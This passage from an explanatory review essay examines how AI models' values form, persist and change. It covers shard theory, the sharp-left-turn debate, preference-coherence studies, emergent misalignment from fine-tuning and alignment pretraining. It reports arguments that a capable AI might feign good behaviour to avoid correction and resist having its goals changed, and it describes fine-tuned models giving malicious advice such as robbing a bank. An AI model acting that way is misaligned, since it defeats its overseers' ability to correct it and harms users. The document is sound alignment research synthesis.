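If the environment alone determines the data, an agent soon loses almost all of its old value. If the agent chooses 90% of the data according to its present values, the same loss takes ten times as long. The agent still loses the value eventually unless it chooses all the data, but an agent that keeps a value for 2,300 steps might finish what it wanted to do long before then.

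The model assumes that the experiences he picks preserve his kindness exactly. He could do better by choosing friends who are kinder than he is. If he picks 90% of his experience and that part teaches a value about 11% stronger than his own, it cancels out the firm's effect. But if he picks everything and each choice teaches a value 5% weaker than his own at the time, he will lose 90% of his kindness in about 460 steps, even though he was trying to protect it throughout.

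Pope portrays agents as influencing which experiences shape their values. Someone who wants to be fit may hide her Oreos, much as the student went to the library to avoid her console. People also try to avoid being tortured into acting against their morals. He thinks no mind is immune to every experience that could break its values, so the important question about a person or an AI is whether it moves towards or away from such experiences.

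He tested this informally on several OpenAI models by describing a button that would make them hate humans. The argument for pressing it was that hating humans would be a good idea for anyone who already hated them. An early model agreed to press the button. A later one refused but couldn't identify the flaw in the argument, and GPT-4 recognized that it confused the model's present preferences with its future ones. These were one person's private tests, and a model that gives a good answer about an imaginary button may still fail to notice a real, gradual change.

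Pope's main worry about AIs choosing their own training data is that they could change gradually in this way. He considers it riskier for AIs to choose their data than to help design new architectures, because a model could learn from its own outputs, change slightly, and then produce slightly different outputs for the next round. The direct effect of each round should be easy to predict, but the combined effect of many rounds is much harder to predict.

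Pope later worked with Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler on AIs that shape their own development or that of their successors. One of their aims was to detect changes nobody had thought to look for. They planned to have an AI compare a model's conversations before and after training and report anything odd. This check would be most useful to an agent like the man who chooses all his experiences and still loses his kindness.

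### The dispute over the sharp left turn

Nate Soares doubts that later data will do much to correct a capable agent's values. In 2022 he warned of what he called a sharp left turn, in which an AI's abilities suddenly improve across many fields while the methods that kept its goals acceptable stop working. He based this partly on human history, since evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but people invented contraception once they became capable enough.

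Pope replies that people became capable suddenly for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. A brain that makes two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. For most of history, nearly everything a generation learned was lost when it died. Once people could pass on even one ten-thousandth of it, culture accumulated information about 100,000 times faster than genes did. AI developers don't discard a billion steps of learning after each small adjustment, so they can't get a similar speedup by starting to preserve that learning.

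Critics answered that other animals, such as songbirds, also learn from their elders, so the ability to pass on knowledge can't be the whole explanation. Pope allows that AI might improve very quickly for other reasons, such as AIs doing AI research or collecting new data themselves.

Pope also rejects the usual lesson about values. A modern person who loves ice cream is a new learner whose reward system responds to sugar and fat, and who has eaten ice cream. She didn't first learn to want gazelle meat and then change her mind. Her ancestors had similar reward systems but ate different food. This supports Pope's view that data shape values, but it is little evidence of whether new data would overturn the values of a single agent that had been learning continuously.

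Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the field of AI alignment, expect such an agent to guard its goals. They make a broader case in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the book's central claim is that life on Earth will end if AI companies succeed in building AI that is smarter than people at everything. Soares and Yudkowsky argue that training would give such an AI goals nobody intended, and that it would try to stop people from changing them. Developers might have excellent data for correcting the AI, but they could use the data only if the AI cooperated or didn't know what they were doing.

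Yudkowsky had earlier given another reason to expect goals to survive experience. Someone who wrongly believes that a bridge will hold finds out when she steps on it, but someone who wants to own every bridge in the world can learn all about bridges without finding a fact that shows her desire to be wrong. More data could therefore make an agent better informed without changing its goals.

Reinforcement can change an agent's goals, since it acts on whatever in the agent led to the reward. But a capable agent might earn its rewards by thinking, "I'll behave well for now, so that nobody changes me." The reward would then strengthen that thought along with the good behavior. Pope finds this unlikely in a mind that learns as people do. He imagines someone who wants as many geese as possible to exist and tries to protect this value by getting as much reward as she can. The most rewarding thing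 might be cocaine, and after taking a lot of it she would probably care less about geese.

Their disagreement depends on what a reward strengthens. The goal can survive if reward mainly strengthens the long-term plan that led the agent to seek reward. But if it mainly strengthens a taste for whatever was rewarding, the agent risks losing the goal through the behavior meant to protect it. Neither the geese nor the story about an AI that pretends shows which effect is more common. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on vague theoretical arguments and long parables instead of evidence. Pope has more evidence about existing models, but he also has to extrapolate to agents far more capable than any he tested.

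Pope expects good values to extend to new situations more easily than skills do. He points out that nobody can name the first 20 proteins needed to build a factory out of molecules, but everyone knows that the factory shouldn't take anyone apart. An AI would have to collect a lot of new data to learn the biology, and people could inspect those data too. His example shows that the right answer is easy to know. Soares wouldn't deny that, but he doubts that the AI would care about the answer.

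Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, reviewed the dispute in 2025. He thinks the comparison with evolution is flawed but part of the worry is still valid. People developed mathematics, science and technology without anyone supplying training data from outside. They came up with ideas, kept the ones that made sense, and built on them. An AI that learned this way would produce much of its own data, and might soon consider options its trainers had never thought about. Pope would reply that science still needs experiments, which take time and leave records. That reply is good for biology but weaker for mathematics, where an agent can make a lot of progress just by thinking.

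### What the reward system adds

Byrnes also emphasizes that experience doesn't teach values by itself. If two children eat the same ice cream, the one whose brain responds more strongly to sugar will learn to want it more. In his account, a large part of the brain learns almost everything from scratch, while a smaller part, built mostly by genes, sends rewards and triggers reactions such as disgust. A person has to learn that licking an armpit is disgusting, but not how to feel disgust.

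In the AXRP interview, Pope describes an experiment that shows how much this smaller part can do. Researchers sprayed very salty water into rats' mouths, and the rats learned to avoid the sprayer. The researchers then injected the rats with a substance that made their bodies react as if they badly needed salt. The rats went straight to the sprayer and tried to get salt water from it, although all their experiences with it had been unpleasant.

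Following Byrnes, Pope explains that the rats' inborn circuits had learned which things predicted a salty taste, and made those things attractive when the body needed salt. The rats had learned from past data where the salt was, but their inborn circuits determined whether they wanted it. A model in which a value moves 10% of the way towards the latest data could not reproduce such a sudden reversal.

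If developers label some of a language model's training text as good and some as bad, they can add the "good" label to a request and immediately get better behavior without further training. An agent that controlled its own labels could change what it pursued just as quickly, so keeping control of its training data wouldn't be enough to preserve its values.

The reward system also limits how far an agent can protect itself by choosing its experience. Byrnes has never wanted to take cocaine, because he knows it could make him an addict. He suggests that an AI could start out in a setting where it can't tamper with its own rewards, and leave once it understands enough to choose not to. But a person who avoids cocaine for life still has to eat, sleep and deal with other people. Her brain rewards some of what she does, and she can't stop learning from those rewards.

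### Twins and inherited values

In 2022, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that shard theory treats the mind too much like a blank slate. Heritability is the share of the differences between people that goes with differences in their genes, and researchers often estimate it by comparing twins. Suppose identical twins have a correlation of 0.5 in some value, while fraternal twins, who share about half as much of the genetic variation, have a correlation of 0.3. A simple estimate doubles the 0.2 gap, making the value 40% heritable.

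Miller cites a 2015 analysis of 17,804 traits in more than 14 million pairs of twins, which found an average heritability of 49%. Political values are about 40% heritable, and religious values, moral intuitions and tastes in food are heritable too. The home that children share usually makes little difference. That seems hard to explain if values come from experience, because parents choose so much of what a young child experiences.

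Pope and Turner argued that genes can't directly specify a fear of death, because each brain learns the concept of death for itself and may store it in a different place. Miller thinks this argument misunderstands evolution. Genes build a spine without containing a picture of one, and gene variants that build better spines spread. The comparison shows that genes can produce complex results without describing them, but not how they would attach a feeling to a concept the brain hasn't learned yet.

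Both Pope and Turner answer that genes can influence values without specifying them. Pope expects almost any value to be about half genetic and half environmental. For example, genes that make sugar more rewarding will make a fondness for sweets more likely. He finds religion harder to explain, but suggests that some people may find awe more rewarding and so learn to seek out places and practices that inspire it. This makes the theory compatible with Miller's figures, but also makes it hard to think of a figure that would have counted against it.

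Experience may still change a highly heritable value. Height is more heritable than most values, yet better food has made whole populations taller. Twin studies explain differences between people only within the range of environments those people have lived in. An AI that edits its memory or trains on its own outputs may go far outside the range of its earlier experience.

Miller also points out that the heritability of behavior tends to rise with age, which may seem odd if experience gradually replaces what people were born with. A common explanation in behavior genetics is that adults choose more of their own surroundings. A child who finds music slightly more rewarding than her sister does may go to the same lessons as her sister at eight, but at thirty have musicians for friends and spend her evenings at concerts. She chose most of the experience that shaped her values.

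## Do more capable models have more coherent preferences and behaviour?

The four views imply different things about more capable models. If planners displace heuristics, a more capable model should keep pursuing long-term goals through more distractions. If reflection matters most, models should become more consistent when they have time to reason. A model that remains a mixture might be consistent where inconsistency has reduced its reward, but its choices elsewhere would still depend on the situation. If data shape values most, models that learned from similar text should have similar preferences, whichever company built them.

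METR estimated in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. The estimate for GPT-4, released in 2023, was about four minutes.

### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models' choices fit a utility function. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%, and had more than 20 models choose between pairs of events by answering "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times, and swapped the order of the options because some models always choose A, or always B, when they have no clear preference.

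They then gave each event an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for some randomness, and looked for the values that best fit this formula:

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ turns 0 into 50%, 1 into 84% and 2 into 98%. Suppose a kayak has an average utility of 2, a parrot 1 and a $10 note 0, each with a variance of 0.5. The model should then choose the kayak over the parrot 84% of the time, and the parrot over the note 84% of the time. The same utilities imply that it should choose the kayak over the note 98% of the time. If it usually chose the note over the kayak instead, no utilities could fit all three preferences.

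The fit improved steadily with model size. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples were circular, like the preferences of the woman with the water, milk and juice. A model that answered at random would have circular preferences in 25% of triples, because two of the eight possible patterns of three choices are circular. The value that larger models gave a gamble was also closer to the average value of its outcomes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

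One experiment came close to testing planning, using 20 two-step scenarios such as working hard and then perhaps getting a promotion. Larger models tended to value the first step according to what it was likely to lead to. This pattern disappeared when the researchers changed the odds so that hard work made a promotion less likely. The models therefore seem to value some things as means, but two steps in a questionnaire are much simpler than a plan that takes days.

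Another result makes the picture less tidy. Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 now or a different sum after a delay, and found that larger models fit a hyperbolic curve better, as people do. A simple version is:

value now = amount / (1 + k × months of delay)

If k is 0.5, $1,300 in a month is worth $867 now, so the agent takes $1,000 today. If both payments are a year further off, the $1,300 is worth $173 now and the $1,000 is worth $143, so the agent plans to wait for the $1,300. When the year is up, it will change its mind and take the $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the curve as a sign that larger models give considerable weight to the future. But an agent that really chose this way would keep abandoning its plans, and a test for circular preferences at a single moment wouldn't detect this.

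Larger models also had more similar utilities to one another, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training text. Pope would expect this. Larger models also assigned lower utility to futures in which their strong preferences had reversed. This is relevant to whether agents retain their goals, although expressing dislike of a change on a questionnaire is much easier than resisting one.

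### When the answer options change

Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated the comparison for the same 11 countries, using a scale from strong preference for one side to strong preference for the other. When the scale had no midpoint, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others. When the researchers added a midpoint labelled "No preference", GPT-4o chose it every time.

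Forcing the model to choose may have turned a slight preference into a large exchange rate. Mazeika and colleagues assumed that the utility of saving N lives is a × ln(N) + b, with a and b depending on the country. As an invented example, suppose a is 0.2 for both Japan and the United States, and b is 0.46 higher for Japan. Saving ten times as many lives also adds 0.46, so the exchange rate is ten lives in the United States to one in Japan. Yet if the variances of the two utilities add up to 1, the model would choose Japan only about 68% of the time when the numbers of lives are equal. Someone who picked a blue box of tea over a red one that often could still say, truthfully enough, that she doesn't mind which she gets.

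GPT-4o may also have learned a habit of declaring all lives equal, which the midpoint allows it to follow. In that case its answers would come from different tendencies in different situations, much as shard theory describes. Adding one more life to one side, like the dollar added to the Fabergé egg, would help show whether GPT-4o is indifferent or has one of Thornley's preferential gaps.

Khan and colleagues found similar instability when they gave models 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. Reversing the order of the options, or asking for the text of an answer instead of its number, often moved a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries. Asking models to explain themselves before rating cover letters for a job also sometimes shifted the ratings considerably.

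But Mazeika and colleagues had checked for some of this. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini ranked events similarly in seven languages, with typing errors, with different labels for the options, and after long passages of unrelated computer code. Their rankings therefore seem robust to many changes in how the question is presented, but less robust to changes in which answers the model may give. Khan and colleagues accept that models could have stable preferences in some narrow settings.

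### Finer tests of consistency

Models still score highly on simple tests of consistency. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) had models choose between investment portfolios and scored the consistency of triples of choices from 0 to 1. The lowest score was 0.957, and several models scored 1.000, but all but one of the open-weight models tended to favour whichever portfolio came first. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of new choices across seven models. However, the outcomes that models preferred did not reliably work as incentives, so a ranking can describe a model's answers very well without having much influence on how it works.

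More demanding tests measure how often a model makes each choice. Suppose it chooses A over B 80% of the time and B over C 75% of the time. If it has one ranking and makes the same kind of random mistakes everywhere, it should choose A over C at least 80% of the time, because A and C are further apart in the ranking than either of the other pairs. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found significant violations of this rule in every model and dataset tested, even after controlling for the prompts, the labels and the order of the options, so no single ranking with that kind of noise could explain the results.

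A model that switches between several rankings could produce such violations, as in this invented case:

| Ranking in use | How often | A or B? | B or C? | A or C? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 55% | A | B | A |
| C, A, B | 25% | A | C | C |
| B, C, A | 20% | B | B | C |

Every ranking here is consistent, but the model as a whole chooses A over C only 55% of the time. The mixture view describes this kind of agent. The rankings might belong to different shards, or to different characters that the model has learned to imitate, and we can't tell which from its choices alone. Such conflicts may also have been rare among Mazeika's 500 events, because almost any ranking would put events as different as an asteroid impact and the gift of a horse in the same order. Moral Machine, one of the newer datasets, consists of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare, where the rankings could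 differ much more.

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested whether preferences extend sensibly to new options. The researchers took 100 of Mazeika's events and had another model write three better and three worse versions of each. For example, a new park might range from a strip of grass to a large nature reserve. The model being tested then chose between each of the seven versions and each of 30 other statements, 20 times per pair. A model that prefers the park to another option should also prefer a better park to that option, so its rate of choosing the park should never fall as the park improves. The table shows how often versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed this test.

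| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The largest model was less consistent than the middle one, both with and without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues tentatively suggest that training a small model on the outputs of a larger one (distillation) may make the small model more consistent than the larger one.

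The test is strict, because a single dip among six steps counts as a failure. If each step had an independent 5% chance of a dip, a model would pass only about 74% of the time, so Mini's preferences may be nearly orderly. The result also depends on what counts as better. The researchers removed ladders that another model, GPT-5.5, couldn't put in the expected order, but a model with unusual values could fail even if its preferences were perfectly consistent.

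Reasoning helped at every model size, by between 17 and 33 percentage points. This partly supports the view that reflection produces coherence. However, the models considered one choice at a time, and nothing carried over to the next. For a values handshake, an agent would have to notice that its choices conflict and then change how it makes later ones.

None of these models had to carry out the options they said they preferred. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) required 20 models to carry out whichever task they chose. Like Mazeika and colleagues, they found that circular preferences were rarer in more capable models. The models tended to choose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was dull, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. They also avoided questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't want to hear. Based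 on the fitted scores, a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one about 14% of the time.

The models came from ten companies, but their preferences about which kinds of question to answer were similar, with a typical rank correlation of 0.79. The correlation was lower for professional tasks, at 0.5 to 0.6. The similarity again fits the view that data matter most. But Wang and colleagues point out that many of the preferences have no obvious source in training, since developers often reward models for doing dull work.

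The models most preferred questions that called for the kind of text they write when free to write anything. Wang and colleagues call this a preference for "leisure", but it could simply be a habit of choosing familiar text. Such a habit would be stable across many choices and would pass a test for circular preferences, even if the model pursued nothing beyond its current answer.

### Consistent errors and random errors

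Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, examined mistakes instead of preferences. They wanted to know whether capable models will fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They had models attempt the same questions at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their average. If the right answer is 100 and a model always outputs 90, its squared error is 100, all from bias. If it outputs 90 half the time and 110 half the time, its squared error is also 100, but all from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share due to variance "error-incoherence". For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula that compares probabilities, and other versions gave similar results.

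They tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family of open models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Harder questions need more reasoning, which could explain the pattern, so they also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts was more erratic than the shorter half, but about as accurate.

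Giving the models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in most of them. This is compatible with the results of Ajayi and colleagues, because a larger budget can make a model steadier overall even if the model reasons for an unusually long time when it is having difficulty with the problem.

Model size had mixed effects on consistency. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions but less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks of various sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger networks ended up closer to the lowest point, and bias shrank much faster than variance as size increased. The networks seemed to learn the right target sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

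An example with invented numbers shows how a model can improve while its error-incoherence rises:

| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 60 | 40 | 100 | 40% |
| Larger model | 10 | 20 | 30 | 67% |
| Larger model, average of four attempts | 10 | 5 | 15 | 33% |

The larger model has less bias and less variance, but its bias has fallen by a larger proportion. Averaging four attempts divides the variance by four and leaves the bias unchanged. This works for exam questions, but an agent can't average away an action it has already taken, such as sending an email.

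Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a stable goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a forum essay, disputes this because the study measures incoherence as the ratio of variance to total error. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost completely incoherent, though it hardly ever makes a mistake, while a rock would count as perfectly coherent. The essay also objects that the study leaves out AIs that hide their goals. Such an AI might answer every test question correctly, and its goal would then add nothing to the measured bias or variance.

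Others have criticised the experiments themselves. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that grouping questions by reasoning length doesn't establish the conclusion. Comparing attempts at the same question partly addresses this, but an attempt may be long because it had already gone wrong. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

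Agents can succeed at ever longer tasks on METR's benchmark while becoming less coherent, because METR measures how often a model succeeds and error-incoherence describes only the errors it still makes. The larger model in the table is an example. A reader asked how both trends could hold in the discussion of *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*.

The bigger problem is that researchers measure bias and variance against a right answer they chose. A woman who wants to get to work may drive one day and take the train another, and a score based on her route would make her look erratic. Researchers would have to score the outcome she wanted, but if a model has unintended goals, nobody knows which outcome to score. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that they measured tasks with clear targets. They also worry that consistent error could still come to dominate if developers reward the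 wrong thing.

### Looking for goals inside networks

Another approach is to look for the goals themselves. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a small network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner, so going to the corner earned nearly as much reward as going to the cheese. When the cheese was later placed anywhere in the maze, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

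The network's choice of route was partly predictable. In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes diverged, three measures of distance correctly predicted whether it would reach the cheese 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "yes". The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after controlling for the number of steps to get there. The network went for cheese just behind a wall more often than the number of steps would suggest, which looks more like a reaction to seeing cheese than a calculation about reaching it.

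The researchers found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network tracked the position of the cheese. They replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze. This changed the network's most likely move in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. They could often send the network to a chosen spot by raising just one of 32,768 activation values. Moving the real cheese worked even better, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it.

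The researchers could weaken the pull of the cheese and strengthen the pull of the corner, either separately or together. This is probably the clearest evidence that training can leave an agent with more than one goal, each active in some situations. But training had never made the two goals compete, and the network couldn't change itself, so the result is little evidence of whether a mixture of goals would last in an agent that reflects or keeps learning.

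Later work on language models has found traces of both values and targets. Mazeika and colleagues could read a model's utilities from its internal activity with a linear formula, and this worked better in larger models. Unlike Mini and colleagues in the cheese experiment, they didn't change that activity to see whether the model's choices changed too, so the model may not use the information they read.

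In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that moved around a grid towards a target. The model had a rough internal map of its own position and the target's, and its moves were broadly consistent with that map. When the model reasoned, its internal activity shifted away from the map and towards the next move. This shows that a model can represent a target someone has given it, but not whether it has targets of its own that last from one task to the next.

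### What a test of long-horizon control would need

Tests of pairwise choices can detect coherence, at least among the options they include, but not displacement, because an agent with only simple habits, like the infant with the juice and milk, could pass them. Success at long tasks isn't conclusive either, because whatever keeps the system on course may be outside the model, as in Soares's argument.

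Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, separate three things that people often call "long-horizon": the number of steps a task needs, the amount of text a model can take in at once, and whether information lasts between sessions. They consider it an open problem how much of an agent's ability at long tasks comes from the model rather than its harness.

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Push Your Agent*, tested whether agents would keep working until they had collected a required number of valid items. Agents often submitted duplicates or stopped early. In one set of tasks, agents with ordinary control programs, or harnesses, never finished, but a harness that kept a list of the remaining work raised the success rate to between 25% and 50%. An observer who saw only the finished work might have mistaken the harness's effect for greater persistence in the model.

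A test for long-horizon control inside a model would need a goal that no prompt, note or control program keeps repeating, an early choice that matters only much later, and a habit that favours the opposite choice. For example, an agent might have to fetch a key at the start to open a door 200 steps later, while coins it has learned to grab lie in the opposite direction. If changing only what is behind the door changes the agent's first move, then something inside the agent is basing that move on an outcome at least 200 steps away.

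That would establish planning in one setting. To show displacement, researchers would need to repeat the test in many settings and at several stages of training, and see whether the distant goal overrides more habits as training continues. They could also edit the agent's internal representation of the goal, as Mini and colleagues did, and check whether its early choices change in every setting or only in that maze.

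Even then, a trained agent might fetch the key out of habit. To find out, researchers could adapt Adams and Dickinson's test with the rats. They could let the agent learn, somewhere else, that whatever is behind the door has become worthless, and then see whether it still goes for the key.

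## When new training meets a model's existing values, which prevails?

Developers train a language model in stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict a huge amount of text, most of it from the web. In post-training, developers use rewards and a much smaller set of examples to turn it into a helpful and harmless assistant. They or their customers may then train it a little more on examples of a particular task (fine-tuning). The model already has tendencies when each stage after pretraining begins, so researchers can compare its behavior before and after.

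The comparisons provide separate evidence about two claims: that a model's values come from the data it has learned from, whatever its architecture, and that new training data will outweigh what it has already learned.

### A few thousand bad answers

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. Afterwards, the model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including arguments for enslaving humans. Researchers call this spread from a narrow task to general behavior emergent misalignment.

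Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and found that training on bad advice has the same effect as training on bad code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, personal finance and car maintenance, and then write correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Training on the wrong answers in any field made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while training on the correct ones did not. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

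The same thing happened under reinforcement learning. The OpenAI researchers rewarded o3-mini, a model that reasons before it answers, for giving inaccurate answers in one field. It became misaligned in several of the fields they tried. A reward is only a number and contains very little information about how to be malicious, so the model must already have had most of that information.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, measured the effect in four open-weight models. They fine-tuned each on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, then asked it eight open-ended questions 30 times each. Between 17% and 35% of the answers were misaligned. Models fine-tuned on good answers in the same fields gave misaligned answers at most 0.4% of the time.

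A small amount of new data can change a model's behavior far outside the subject of the data. This happens in models from different companies, which fits the claim that architecture matters little, but it is weak evidence because all of these models are transformers. The change is also incomplete. Most of the answers were still not misaligned, and *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that such a model can continue to refuse directly harmful requests. A model that recommends bank robbery to a bored user but declines to help with a crime seems to have a mixture of values whose balance has shifted, rather than to have exchanged one consistent set for another.

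### Characters the model already knew

To find what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's internal activity into many individual features. They trained it on GPT-4o's activity on pretraining text. Out of 2.1 million features, they tested the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after training on bad answers, and selected ten that strongly controlled misalignment. They called the most powerful one the "toxic persona". Adding it to the activity of ordinary GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions made them behave better. Some of the reasoning models wrote, before answering, that they were taking on a "bad boy persona".

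In one of the public models, Vetter and colleagues produced misaligned answers 62% of the time by strengthening a single feature, without using any bad advice. To find out what such features respond to, they searched a million web documents as a substitute for pretraining data, which developers rarely disclose. The search repeatedly turned up stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) makes the case for an earlier origin more directly, because it identifies the relevant part of a model's activity before anyone has trained the model to misbehave.

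An actor who has seen a hundred gangster films needs only one line of direction to play a gangster. The direction changes his whole performance, but he learned nearly all of it from the films. If emergent misalignment works this way, new training data select a character from those the model learned from older data. That would be fairly strong evidence that values come from data, since both sets of data shape the result. It would be weaker evidence that new data outweigh old than the size of the change suggests, because the older data determined which characters were available.

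Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on the villain stories themselves, which did not reliably make the models misaligned. The same content did when another model rewrote it as questions and answers. Either the format or the machine-made phrasing could be responsible. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on chemistry answers that people had posted online. The answers with the most downvotes caused broad misalignment, so machine phrasing can't be essential. But the answers with the most upvotes also caused some, which suggests that part of the effect is ordinary forgetting of earlier safety training. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, human-written data produced broad misalignment only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned one had become slightly incoherent.

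Zhang and colleagues also tried to separate the influence of the old model from that of the new data. Before any bad training, they recorded the model's internal activity as it read each test question. This activity predicted between 20% and 50% of the variation across questions in how harmless the answers were after the bad training. The old model didn't determine everything, since fine-tuning it on different bad datasets produced different patterns of harm. The percentages also only concern which questions get more harmful answers, and don't explain why the model became misaligned in the first place.

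The change is also easy to undo. Wang and colleagues completely removed the misalignment that training on insecure code had caused in GPT-4o, using only 200 harmless examples. The insecure-code training had used 6,000 examples, although nobody has shown that all of them were necessary. One explanation is that the model's earlier good behavior was still there and took little training to bring back.

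*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason to be careful with such results. Its experiments also showed almost instant recovery at first, but most of it came from a difference in length between the good and bad answers. With the lengths equalized, further training could make the models misaligned, then aligned, then misaligned again. Their behavior therefore seems to follow the latest training data rather than return to lasting values. The models may still store both kinds of behavior throughout, with each round of training only switching between them.

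### What a model reads about AI

Fine-tuning experiments start with a finished model, so they can't show where its original tendencies came from. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models from scratch to find out whether stories and articles about AI affect how a model behaves when asked to act as an AI. Each had 6.9 billion weights and learned from about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most of the discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus a further 1% of machine-written documents, which described AIs behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

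The models then answered 4,174 questions about what an AI assistant would do, each with one good and one bad option. In one question, an AI designing its successor can give it the goals the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The researchers wrote documents about situations like those in 2,671 of the questions and wrote none for the rest, to test whether the effect would spread. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option before any post-training.

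| What the model read about AI | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The good documents had by far the largest effect, and it carried over fully to questions they didn't cover. The bad documents made little difference, perhaps because the web already contains plenty of stories about dangerous machines. All four models had the same architecture, so the results show that changing about 1% of the data can greatly change a model's answers, but they can't compare the importance of data with that of design.

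Tice and colleagues then gave all the models identical post-training, with more than 2 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read about good AIs chose the bad option 9% of the time, and the model that had read ordinary text chose it 34% of the time. Post-training had narrowed the gap between them but not closed it, which is evidence against the idea that new data simply replaces what a model learned before. The result is less surprising given the researchers' explanation that most of the safety examples in post-training were about refusing toxic or dangerous requests, and very few were about an AI deceiving its developers or seeking power.

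When the new data do bear directly on behavior, early good examples seem to give little protection. Tice and colleagues found that models trained on text about good AIs did not resist emergent misalignment. Training on a narrow set of bad answers overrode a tendency that had lasted through millions of ordinary conversations.

The timing of training data also matters. The researchers took a model that had finished pretraining on ordinary text and trained it on another billion tokens, half of them about good AIs. After post-training, it chose the bad option 15.2% of the time. A model trained on such documents throughout pretraining did so 13.2% of the time, but it was trained on eleven times as many of them. Before post-training, documents added late had a larger effect than documents spread throughout training. Recent data therefore have a disproportionately large effect, which supports the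 claim about new data, at least while the model is learning from the same kind of text.

More surprisingly, although before post-training the model given extra stories about bad AIs behaved worse than the one given ordinary text, it behaved better afterward. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clear idea of bad behavior may be easier to train out of it. If so, early data can strongly affect a model's later behavior even if the tendency it first produced doesn't survive.

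The test uses multiple-choice questions about an imaginary AI, which are much easier to answer well than it is to behave well during a long task, but these models are too weak for a more realistic test. The researchers could afford only one training run of each kind, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

### The pull of pretraining

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that a fine-tuned model generally tends to return to the behavior it learned in pretraining. They call this elasticity and derive it from the link between prediction and compression.

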